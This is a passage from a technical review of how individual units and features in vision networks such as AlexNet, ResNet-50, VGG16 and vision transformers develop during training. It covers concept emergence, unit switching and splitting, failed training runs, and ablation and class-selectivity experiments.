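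In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured complexity more directly. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction across many units, from the layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover each feature from the activity of earlier layers. They counted a feature as simple if it could be recovered throughout the network and complex if it could be recovered only near the end.

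Simple features dominated early in the 90 epochs of training, and complex ones emerged gradually. The simple ones included lines and features that were in effect colour detectors for grass and sky. Grass and sky were also among the concepts that filled AlexNet's conv5 at iteration 12,164, which supports the view that AlexNet's first "object" detectors were visually simple. Fel and colleagues also found that simple features tend to reach the final layer through the residual connections, as the architectural explanation requires. However, they studied directions rather than individual units, so their results don't show that any unit went from simple to complex.

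Two studies from 2026 extend the question to vision transformers. *IRIS* (2026) follows the large OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 through its public checkpoints and measures how selectively units respond to a low-level property, the angle of an edge. The earlier layers, which are the most selective, became so very early in training. The deep layers gradually lost their selectivity and ended below the level of an untrained network.

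Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At many points in training, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the layer's activity using a few features from a large learned dictionary. They called a feature class-specific if its second-strongest class activated it less than half as much as its strongest.

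| Epoch | Active features examined | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Three-quarters of the rise in the class-specific share came in the first 100 epochs. Järve and colleagues relate this to the earlier finding that networks learn low-level features first. The link is loose, because their remaining category includes every feature not specific to one class or a small group of related classes, even complex features that many classes share. Their data on persistence are more informative. Features found in the middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived, whereas some in the early layers lasted through most of training. This would fit Zimmermann and colleagues' proposal that simple detectors in the later layers are replaced.

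The training objective also affects how far a network moves beyond simple features. Khan and colleagues compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, using images altered to make the network misclassify them. Their concepts were similar at first and diverged after epoch 5. By the end of training, the normally trained network had 2 colour units and the adversarially trained one had 30. Khan and colleagues think that small alterations easily disrupt fine details, which many object detectors rely on, while colours are more robust.

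Good evidence from several architectures, and from methods with different biases, shows that detectors for simple concepts appear before detectors for complex ones. The stronger claim, that every unit in a late layer begins as a texture detector, depends mostly on one snapshot of one network and on a labelling method that probably favours textures. Many units at that stage may not yet detect anything that has a name.

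### Variety grows before accuracy

ConceptEvo's map provides another estimate of how early a network's concepts spread out. Park and colleagues measured diversity by differential entropy, which is higher when the units are more scattered, and averaged it over the two axes of a two-dimensional version of the map. For points spread evenly along a line, the entropy is the logarithm of the line's length, so it is negative if the length is less than 1.

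In a well-trained VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, diversity was 1.10 at epoch 0, 1.90 at epoch 5, 2.06 at epoch 21 and 2.09 at epoch 207. About 80% of the increase had happened by epoch 5, when the network classified only about a quarter of its training images correctly. Training accuracy then tripled while diversity hardly changed. As in AlexNet, much of the training came after the concepts had mostly spread out on the map, though this spread doesn't measure how good each detector is.

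*The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports a similar result for whole layers. In a ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the last layer before the output came to resemble a pattern shared by many vision networks within the first 10% of training, before accuracy levelled off. Three other combinations of architecture and training objective behaved the same way. These tests used 11 checkpoints. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first after the start was at the 10% mark, so the resemblance could have developed at any time before then.

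### What failed training looks like

When the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is too high, the variety of concepts can collapse. Park and colleagues trained three networks this way:

| Network | Learning rate (normal rate) | Epochs | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.05 (0.01) | 3, 12, 13, 14 | 1.89, 1.48, −1.80, −1.80 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (0.004) | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 1.83, 1.64, 1.59, 1.52 |
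| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (0.045) | 4, 70, 71, 100 | 1.82, 1.32, 1.54, 1.80 |

The VGG16 developed normally up to epoch 3. Between epochs 12 and 13 its diversity fell by 3.28, which corresponds to a spread about 27 times narrower along each axis, with natural logarithms. Almost all the units in its last convolutional layer then responded mainly to image backgrounds, as did over 30% of those in the ConvNeXt. Another 40 epochs didn't restore the VGG16's concepts. Park and colleagues point out that the damage was visible before accuracy reached zero, so a researcher watching the map could have stopped the run early.

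The InceptionV3's accuracy collapsed at epoch 70, when its diversity was lowest, but both recovered within 30 epochs. Park and colleagues think this was possible because many concepts had survived. The diversity score alone would not have predicted the recovery. The InceptionV3 fell to 1.32, lower than the 1.52 of the ConvNeXt, which Park and colleagues considered unlikely to recover, and the healthy VGG16 began at only 1.10. A sudden fall is therefore a more useful warning than any particular value, at least until someone has tested the measure on many more failed runs.

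Khan and colleagues saw a different failure in their ResNet-18. With a fixed high learning rate, the network reached only 3% accuracy and its units never spread out. They then tested whether encouraging variety would improve a healthy network, by adding the anchor distance to the training loss. In a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.3% and the number of units above the cut-off rose from 106 to 148. In a ResNet-50, accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, less than the variation between runs, and the number of such units fell from 544 to 361. Greater variety may help a little, but these results don't suggest that a lack of it is what usually limits accuracy.

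Overfitting, in which a network fits its training images much better than new ones, has a subtler effect. Park and colleagues overfitted a VGG16 by removing dropout. By epoch 30, it correctly classified 99% of its training images and 37% of the test images. They measured how far the average unit moved on the map while training accuracy rose from about 25% to 50%, and from about 50% to 75%. The overfitted network's units moved 7% less than the well-trained VGG16's in the first interval and 39% less in the second. In an overfitted ConvNeXt, the differences were only 1% and 5%.

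The slower evolution of concepts that Park and colleagues describe is slower only relative to accuracy. The well-trained VGG16 took 186 epochs to go from 50% to 75% accuracy, while the overfitted one took fewer than 30. Per epoch, the overfitted network's units moved more than three times as far. A plausible interpretation is that the overfitted network improved its training accuracy partly by memorising images, which required less change in what its units detect.

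### Interpretable units from pruning alone

Some units can become interpretable when a network is pruned, without any change to the weights they keep. Khan and colleagues found this while testing the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task equally well by itself. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, deleted 40% of its weights and reset the rest to their original random values. They repeated this cycle eight times, which would leave about 1.7% of the weights. After training, the final network reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 94.3% before any pruning.

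After each round of pruning, the remaining weights were reset to their initial random values, and the units were labelled before training resumed. The number of interpretable units in the last stage still increased over the rounds. Most of the new concepts were simple ones such as colours, and the number of texture units fell. Some units that matched no concept after the first round of pruning matched one after the fourth.

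These networks are only partly untrained, because training determined which weights to delete. The method removes the weights that are smallest after training, and earlier research on pruning found that many of these were moving toward zero anyway. Setting them to zero in advance therefore reproduces part of what training does. Deleting the same number of weights at random would show how much of the effect depends on using training to choose them, and how much comes from giving each unit fewer inputs, since a unit with only a few connections might respond to one colour by chance.

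## How single units switch, specialise and split

Some units in a network trained from scratch start detecting their final concept very early in training and keep detecting it. Others detect something else first, or start with a simple pattern and gradually narrow to a specific thing.

### Switches in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues followed six conv5 units of their Places205 AlexNet through training. Unit 138 already detected snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, when the network had seen about 626,000 images, roughly a quarter of one pass through the dataset. This was still its top label at iteration 1,200,818. Units 74 and 108 both detected roads first, then unit 74 became a car detector and unit 108 an airplane detector.

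These switches are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that units stay within one concept category, because Broden classes roads, cars and airplanes all as objects. Under that claim, a unit can switch between objects that look very different, but not from "striped" to "car".

Unit 74's switch from road to car may have been more gradual than its labels suggest, because IoU favours concepts that cover fewer pixels. Suppose that roads cover 600,000 pixels of the probe images, cars cover 100,000, and the unit's mask covers 60,000. If half the mask lies on roads, the IoU for "road" is 30,000 / 630,000, or 0.048. The unit needs only 8,000 mask pixels on cars to score higher for "car", at 8,000 / 152,000, or 0.053. Its top label would be "car" even though nearly four times as much of its mask lay on roads. Top labels alone therefore can't show how much of the unit's response to roads remained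 after the switch.

### From dark backgrounds to birds' heads

ConceptEvo, by Park and colleagues, reports the clearest published cases of specialisation. In an InceptionV3, one unit first detected dark backgrounds, then circles with a dark eye, and finally heads with a dark eye, a concept that helps the network recognise goldfinches. In a ConvNeXt, units that first detected abstract patterns came to detect dog-related concepts useful for the class "Shetland sheepdog". A VGG16 unit changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands.

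The goldfinch unit narrowed only in a loose sense, since a head with a dark eye is not a kind of dark background. The unit seems to have kept responding to a dark patch, but only with more and more structure around it. A stricter test would check whether the images that excite the unit late in training are a subset of those that excited it early. Ten top images per checkpoint are too few for this test, because a unit that narrowed from all dark areas to dark-eyed heads might have no images in common between its two sets of ten, just like a unit that switched to something unrelated.

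Park and colleagues also selected these examples by how much each change helped the network recognise a particular class. Selecting for benefit to "goldfinch" favours units that end up detecting something bird-like over units that lost their concept. The examples are good evidence that specialisation happens, but they don't show how common it is.

*Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) follows one last-layer unit in a much smaller network over 30 epochs of supervised training. It tracks where in the picture the unit responds, so the result doesn't depend on naming the unit's top images. The response gradually narrowed to a dorsal fin and the lower end of a tail, two of the four features that mattered for the categories. The dataset was small and the network overfitted it, which probably made the narrowing more extreme than it would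 be in a large classifier.

Units can specialise in simple properties rather than objects. In the large vision transformer that *IRIS* examines, the middle layers had more units selective for the angle of an edge after training than an untrained network has. The deep layers did not show this increase.

Language models provide examples of both narrowing and broadening. *TopK Language Models* (2025) traces a unit that became specialised in the word "work", and reports that the most selective units grew more selective during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), some features that began with particular tokens (the pieces of text a model takes as input) later represented abstract grammatical roles. Narrowing is therefore not a general rule of training, although most published vision examples show it.

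### Units that settle

In Khan and colleagues' scene-classifying ResNet-18, the two units that settled by epoch 10 were units 114 and 168. The published map shows only the start and end of the remaining 30 epochs, so a temporary change in between would not appear. Unit 168 had the early "zigzagged" label, so it may have changed category, unless CLIP-Dissect's probable bias toward textures explains that label.

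The AlexNet unit lists provide larger-scale evidence that detectors settle during training. Few detectors changed their top label in the second half of the long training run, and most of those that did seem to have had two labels with nearly equal scores.

Detailed histories exist for very few units. Zhou and colleagues show histories for six of the 256 units in conv5, and Khan and colleagues for three of the 512 in their network's last stage. Slides from a talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, add the history of unit 23. All are illustrations rather than random samples. Even six random units would be too few to estimate how often units switch. If one unit in ten switched objects during training, a random six would include no switch about half the time.

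### Splitting and duplication

A unit splits when several narrower units divide up what it used to detect. Duplication, in which several units share one label, is much easier to find than splitting. The last stage of Khan and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, compared with 1, 3 and 3 in the adversarially trained version.

Large networks have many units that detect the same concept. According to the slides by Zhou and colleagues, an AlexNet trained on Places had 81 object detectors for 40 objects, or about two per object, while a ResNet had 774 for 84, or about nine per object. Zhou and colleagues also widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet. Increasing it from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. Beyond a certain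 width, the extra units apparently repeat existing concepts or match none.

The fifteen dog units may each have learned to detect dogs independently, just as almost every last-layer unit in the small fin-and-tail network learned one or both of the same two features. The counts therefore don't show that one dog unit turned into fifteen.

A unit can't divide, because the number of channels is fixed. A split must therefore involve at least one unit that previously did something else. To demonstrate a split, a researcher would have to show that a single earlier unit responded to all the images that the narrower detectors now divide between them. The original unit must also have stopped responding to the images that the other units now detect. Otherwise, those units only duplicate part of what it still does.

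A single top label per unit can't provide this evidence. Take two invented units, A and B, and a vocabulary that contains "dog" but no breeds:

| | A, earlier | B, earlier | A, later | B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses if A splits | huskies and spaniels | roads | huskies | spaniels |
| Responses if B duplicates A | huskies and spaniels | roads | huskies and spaniels | huskies and spaniels |
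| Top labels in both cases | dog | road | dog | dog |

A larger vocabulary would help in this example, but it could also hide a split. If the units' labels became "head" and "leg", the split would look like two unrelated switches. To tell a split from two switches, researchers need the units' responses to individual images at both checkpoints.

### Attempts to trace splits

Most research on splitting concerns features that sparse autoencoders extract, where the term usually has a different meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines feature splitting as an effect of enlarging the autoencoder. A feature for "bank" in a small autoencoder may become separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. The network itself does not change, so this kind of splitting is not a stage of its development.

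The methods could still be useful for following training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares feature-finding tools of different sizes by matching features that write their output in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.5). A feature with more than one match in the larger version counts as evidence of a split. The results were similar for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. Applying the same count to checkpoints instead of sizes would give candidates for splits over time.

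Järve and colleagues came close to such a count in their vision transformer. They correlated every feature at one checkpoint with every feature at another, but kept only the best match for each. A feature that split in two would therefore look like one that survived but changed, or like one that vanished if neither half resembled it enough. They warn that a low score in their other test, which applies one checkpoint's autoencoder to another checkpoint, may also mean that a feature has split.

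Their counts of feature types don't suggest that class-specific features came mainly from splitting broader ones. At epoch 1, they found some single-class features but none specific to a small group of related classes, and by epoch 300 they found only 42 of these group features. If features for groups such as "dogs" regularly split into features for breeds, the group features should appear first.

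*Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* (2026), by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, reports that in 55 training runs, features general to the whole task came first, then features for groups of classes, then features for single classes. According to the study's entry in Nature Portfolio's *Machine Learning Checklist*, the networks were a ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a hybrid of the two. The datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, have far fewer classes than the full ImageNet.

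Different definitions may explain much of the disagreement. Järve and colleagues count a group feature only if two to ten classes activate it at similar strength and share an immediate parent in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Looser group features would fall into their "other" category, which held 755 of the 825 active features at epoch 1. Even if group features appeared first, they may not have split into class features, which could have formed separately while the group features stayed as they were.

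A language-model study illustrates how misleading an apparent family tree can be. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, matched features one to one between checkpoints. This rules out splits by design: if a feature divides, at most one half continues its history and any other half counts as newly born. They then looked for nesting between layers. For a broad feature $u$ and a narrower feature $v$ in a deeper layer, they calculated

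$$\frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_v|}$$

where $T_u$ and $T_v$ are the sets of tokens that activate each feature. A high value means that $u$ is active almost wherever $v$ is. In the smaller of their two models, such links eventually connected 64% of the active features to just 51 long-lasting ones, most of which had formed in the first 1% of training.

This structure only superficially resembles large-scale splitting, because most of the nested features were active in the same contexts as the broader ones without being narrower versions of them. Stecher and colleagues examined 916 links within the structure, and in 99.6% of them the two linked features shared fewer than half of their top eight tokens.

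*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) traces splits most directly, but in a feature-finding tool as it trains, not in a vision network. The tool is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that represents each feature with a block of several dimensions. The study followed 83 pairs of blocks that shared a feature. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in that feature at about the third epoch, then diverged until they captured almost perpendicular components of it. The pairs therefore started as near-duplicates rather than splitting from a single block. If units in vision networks behave similarly, some of the 15 dog units could have begun alike and later come to cover different dogs.

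In studies that fit a new autoencoder at every checkpoint, the refitting itself also moves the features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous set of research files, proposes measuring this movement by refitting the autoencoder on an unchanged network. Only a change larger than this would be evidence that the network's own features had moved or split. Single units don't need this correction, but no study appears to have traced a vision unit's concept into several later units, or several units' concepts into one.

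### Why a unit takes one concept and not another

Chance must play some part in which unit comes to detect which concept. Before training, the units of a layer are interchangeable because their weights come from the same random distribution and swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Only the initial weights and random events during training, such as the order of the images, can make unit 74 the car detector instead of unit 75.

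The initial weights may give some units a head start. Khan and colleagues' pruned networks contained colour detectors even though the remaining weights still had their initial random values. In Stecher and colleagues' language models, about a third of the long-lasting features were weakly active before the first update. Features with more varied activity early in training were also more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the most varied quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the least varied quarter. These figures help predict which features last, but not which concept a unit will come to detect.

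In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) present a theory in which a network's final representation depends on its random initial weights under some conditions and on the structure of the data under others. The theory describes the representation as a whole and doesn't assign concepts to individual units.

A second explanation is that a unit takes on a concept close to what it already responds to. Training changes weights in small steps, so a unit that responds usefully to dark patches needs less adjustment to detect a dark eye than to detect grass. The goldfinch unit fits this explanation, as do units that keep responding to similar colours or textures when fine-tuning changes their concept. *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks* provides some experimental support. Corrupting the boundaries between groups of classes impaired the later development of finer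 distinctions, which suggests that narrower features build on broader ones, though not that the same units represent both.

The third possible explanation is co-occurrence. Cars usually appear on roads, so a road detector is often active when a car is in the picture, and responding to the car as well may help identify the scene. But unit 74 is consistent with both this explanation and the second one, because the lower part of a car in a street photograph is also surrounded by smooth grey surfaces. Unit 108 is slightly better evidence for visual similarity, because airplanes rarely stand on roads, although runways look much like roads.

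The bow-tie class in Park and colleagues' VGG16 is better evidence for co-occurrence. Many of the changes in units that helped the network recognise bow ties were toward detecting hands, necks and faces, which look nothing like a bow tie. Park and colleagues found that over 70% of the class's training images showed a person wearing one. This explains why a hand detector is useful for the class, but not necessarily why the unit became one, since other ImageNet classes with people in their images could have caused the same change.

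## Whether changes in units matter to the network

A unit that comes to detect hands can help a network recognise bow ties only if later layers use its output. The unit's label doesn't show whether they do, because it describes only what the unit responds to. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the unit and measure how the network's predictions change. They can ablate it, replace its activations with those from an earlier checkpoint, or train the network with a penalty that stops such units from forming.

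### Ablation in trained networks

Most published ablations use fully trained networks. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ablated, one at a time, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places365. After each ablation, they measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. Guessing gives 50% on this test.

For the class "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy. Other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's 20 most important units left an average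 accuracy of 53.0% on that class.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit barely affects overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy on a subset of classes. Overall accuracy alone can therefore hide what a unit does. If a unit matters to five classes out of 365, misclassifying every image in those five would lower overall accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

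Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched their concepts better than units important to one class or none. This is good evidence that the network uses some of its concept detectors. But it comes from a single checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the snow unit already mattered for classifying ski resorts before it detected snow.

### Class selectivity in the first epoch

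Earlier researchers had found that ablating a trained network's most class-selective units usually costs little overall accuracy, which left open why such units form. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer at the start of training. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs, each from different random weights. After every epoch, they used 50,000 validation images to calculate a selectivity index for each unit:

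$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation on all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores almost exactly 1. A unit that averages 0.6 on goldfinches and 0.2 on everything else scores 0.5.

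Ranadive and colleagues number the four successive groups of layers in a ResNet-50 as modules 4 to 7. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. Extra checkpoints within that epoch show that the rise had happened by about the 2,000th batch of 128 images, a fifth of the way through. Selectivity then fell quickly over a few epochs and levelled off in modules 4, 5 and 6, but stayed high in module 7, the closest to the output.

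| Module | Index late in training | Response to favourite class, relative to other classes | Ablation that does more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | about 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.5 to 1.9 times | random units |
| 6 | about 0.4 | 2.3 times | random units |
| 7 | about 0.7 | 5.7 times | most selective units |

The early rise in selectivity was less widespread in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 than in the ResNet-50, appearing only in modules 6 and 7, but selectivity eventually settled at about the same levels in all three networks.

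The last column of the table comes from ablations at many points in training. Ranadive and colleagues removed increasing numbers of a module's units, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and measured accuracy, rescaled to run from 0 to 100 at each epoch. In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective units lowered accuracy more in early epochs than in later ones. The trend was less clear in module 5. Random removal lowered accuracy about equally throughout training.

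However, removing random units did more damage than removing selective units in these three modules at every epoch. The selective units were therefore more important early in training than later, but even early on they seem to have been less important than the average unit. Overall accuracy may understate their role, since a unit that favours one class out of 1,000 could matter mainly to a few classes, as the snow detector does. Repeating the ablations and measuring accuracy for each class separately would test this.

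### Penalising selectivity during training

Ablation shows what a network loses immediately when a unit disappears, but not whether the network needed that unit in order to learn. For this, Ranadive and colleagues added the average selectivity index to the training loss, using a method that Leavitt and Morcos had introduced in 2020:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

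Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the index averaged over the chosen modules. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, a positive $\alpha$ rewards it, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. The main experiment used $\alpha = -20$ on modules 4 to 6 but not module 7. This penalty is strong, since an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while a network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9.

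Networks penalized from the start of training (epoch 0) had clearly lower accuracy on both training and validation images. Those penalized starting anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 5 did almost as well as networks with no penalty. Weaker penalties from epoch 0 did less harm, and at $\alpha = -1$ the difference was small. A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 also did worse when the penalty began at epoch 0 than at epoch 5.

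Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class selectivity is critical to learning during the first epoch. The timing effect is convincing, but two of their other results weaken this interpretation. When they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network had caught up by epoch 20. In a longer run with the penalty on for all 60 epochs, it never caught up. A network can therefore learn well without the early rise in selectivity, as long as the penalty doesn't continue. Timing may matter because a trained network can satisfy the penalty with small adjustments that leave its useful features intact, whereas an untrained one has to learn those features under the penalty.

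Rewarding selectivity also reduced accuracy, even at $\alpha = 1$ for a single epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that networks naturally learn roughly the right amount of selectivity. But accuracy would also fall if almost any strong extra pressure disrupted the first epoch. Both the penalty and the reward made the networks predict a few classes too often in the early epochs, which is also consistent with general disruption. Penalising an unrelated property of the activations just as strongly would help to separate the two explanations.

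### Why early layers might become selective

Ranadive and colleagues propose that class-selective units appear in early layers because the network is still nearly linear when they form. In a linear network, each layer only forms weighted sums of its inputs, so several layers can compute only what a single layer could. If the later modules of a ResNet-50 are nearly linear, the residual connections can carry an early unit's signal forward, and a unit that responds slightly more to goldfinches can raise the goldfinch score almost directly. All the layers would then learn crude class signals together, and the early layers would lose theirs once the later ones could combine simpler features in more complex ways.

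The evidence comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that is high when images that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. In six networks, the similarity between module 4 and the later layers, including the output layer, was high for the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. The other pairs of modules showed a similar trend.

The timing fits the hypothesis, but high CKA doesn't establish that the layers in between are linear. Two layers would also have high CKA if both mainly separated bright images from dark ones. A more direct test would replace the later modules with their best linear approximation at each checkpoint and measure how much accuracy the network lost. Ranadive and colleagues present the link as speculation and leave open how selectivity early in training helps the network learn.

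### Class selectivity and visual concepts

These experiments can't show whether concept detectors matter, because class selectivity and concept detection are different properties. The class selectivity index depends on the training classes, whereas Network Dissection compares a unit's activations with marked regions in probe images. A network trained to classify scenes has no "lamp" class, so its lamp detector can be selective only for scene classes such as bedrooms.

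A high index doesn't mean that a unit prefers one class. Suppose a wheel detector responds equally to 50 vehicle classes and not at all to the other 950. Its average response to the 999 classes other than any one of those 50 is 49/999 of its response to that one, so its index is 0.91. A unit that responds equally to half of the classes and not at all to the rest scores 0.33, however accurately it traces the object they share.

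Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared measures of this kind on the same units. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, people named synthetic images that strongly activated unit 183 of conv5 "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". They also examined three units in other networks with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", and two were only about as class-selective as an average conv5 unit in AlexNet.

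Gale and colleagues go further and argue that none of the units they examined should be called an object detector. One AlexNet unit had a selectivity index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, but at the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. This is partly because butterflies are rare, appearing in only 1,241 of the 721,536 images. Even if a threshold wrongly let through just 10% of the other images, about 98% of the images above it would not show butterflies. The unit also gave no response at all to 72 of the butterfly images, which is stronger evidence against calling it a detector. It seems to respond to something common in pictures of monarchs, which a network can use as evidence without having a reliable butterfly detector.

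The two properties also appear at different times. Selectivity had risen in Ranadive and colleagues' networks after about 256,000 training images, whereas object and part detectors began to appear in the Places AlexNet after about 2.5 million. The networks and datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but the early selective units may well have detected simple properties that are more common in some classes, such as the colour blue in images of fish.

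### ConceptEvo's importance score

ConceptEvo includes a test that is closer to the question of whether a unit's change matters. It is separate from the concept map. For one unit $n$ and one class $c$, Park and colleagues calculate how a change in the unit's activations between an earlier checkpoint $t$ and a later one $t'$ would affect the score for the class:

$$S_n(x) = \nabla h_c^{t}\bigl(Z^{t}(x)\bigr) \cdot \Delta Z_n(x)$$

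Here $Z^{t}(x)$ contains the activation maps of the unit's whole layer for image $x$ at the earlier checkpoint, and $h_c^{t}$ is the rest of the earlier network, which turns those maps into a score for class $c$. The gradient $\nabla h_c^{t}$ gives the change in that score for a small increase in each activation. $\Delta Z_n(x)$ is the later map of unit $n$ minus the earlier one, with zeros for all other units. If the product is positive, a small step toward the unit's later map raises the class score.

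The importance of the change is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

$$I_n = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_n(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

where $X_c$ is the set of images of class $c$. In the VGG16, the unit that changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands scored 0.92 for "bow tie", so the change pushed the score in the right direction for 92% of the bow-tie images.

The score measures how often a change helps, but not how much. A change that raises the class score slightly on 92% of images ranks above one that raises it a lot on 60%. The measure also relies on the earlier network's later layers, which may use the unit differently by the time the change is complete. The score of 0.92 therefore shows that responding to hands would have helped the earlier network, but it doesn't show that the later network depends on that response.

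Park and colleagues checked the score by reverting units in the later network to their earlier activations. They did this for a VGG16, an InceptionV3 and a ConvNeXt, using checkpoints spaced by training accuracy. For each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they sampled 128 images and ranked a layer's units by importance. They divided the ranking into four equal bins and reverted one bin at a time. They averaged the change in accuracy over the layers and repeated the procedure five times with new samples.

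Reverting the most important quarter of units reduced accuracy the most, and the damage shrank with each less important bin. Reverting a random quarter did damage between that of the second and third bins, roughly as expected, since a random quarter contains units from all four bins. Reverting the least important quarter sometimes raised accuracy on the class, which suggests that some changes interfere with one class, perhaps while helping others. The same ordering appeared on test images.

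This is good evidence that the score can identify changes that matter to a class, but weaker evidence that changes of *concept* matter, because neither the score nor the test uses the unit's position on the concept map. If a hand detector's activations double between two checkpoints, Park and colleagues' method counts this as a change, although the unit still detects hands. Reverting the unit would halve its output and could reduce accuracy. Later layers may also have adapted to the new activations, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from a mismatch between those layers and the earlier activations.

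A study could control for this by pairing each unit that moved far on the map with one that stayed in place but whose activations changed by the same amount. If reverting the units that moved did more damage, the change of concept would be the likely reason. Park and colleagues reverted a quarter of a layer at a time to save computation, so their test also doesn't measure how much any single unit's change matters.

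### Causal tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies follow features through vision training in more detail, but mostly without intervening. Neither the study by Järve and colleagues nor *IRIS* includes ablations at different checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the growth in class-specific features and the loss of edge selectivity in deep layers changed what the network relies on.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a trained vision transformer, the components that drove the classification increasingly differed from the most strongly active ones. Some of the most active components worked against the correct class. A study that follows only the strongest responses could therefore follow the wrong components. Like the 2020 ablations, though, this result describes a network after training.

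The closest recent example of a causal comparison between checkpoints is in language models. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints together so that they share one dictionary of features. It compares each feature's indirect effect (how much the model's output depends on that feature) after 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Simple or uninterpretable features faded, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger. Some features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, so stable accuracy doesn't imply that a model still reaches its answers in the same way.

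*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), another language-model study, gives a reason to be careful with single-unit ablations at any checkpoint. Ablating the output of a readable unit changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of prediction error. The study attributes this to many units carrying the same feature and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. Ablating one unit in the Places VGG16, a vision network, can measurably affect particular classes. But where a layer has fifteen dog units, removing one could have little effect even if the network relies heavily on detecting dogs.

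No published vision study appears to have both labelled and ablated the same unit at every checkpoint. Doing so for unit 74 of the Places AlexNet would show whether removing the unit hurt performance on different scene classes after its label changed from "road" to "car".

### Interpretability and accuracy

Khan and colleagues added the anchor distance to the training loss as a regulariser to encourage a wider variety of concepts. Network Dissection's IoU has no usable gradient for training, so they used a version of CLIP-Dissect's score that has one. They probed the networks with small batches of Places images during training, then measured the finished networks with Broden.

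| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable units in last stage | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normal | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106 (21%) | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, regularised | 48.33 ± 0.08% | 148 (29%) | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544 (27%) | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, regularised | 49.32 ± 0.02% | 361 (18%) | 0.27 |

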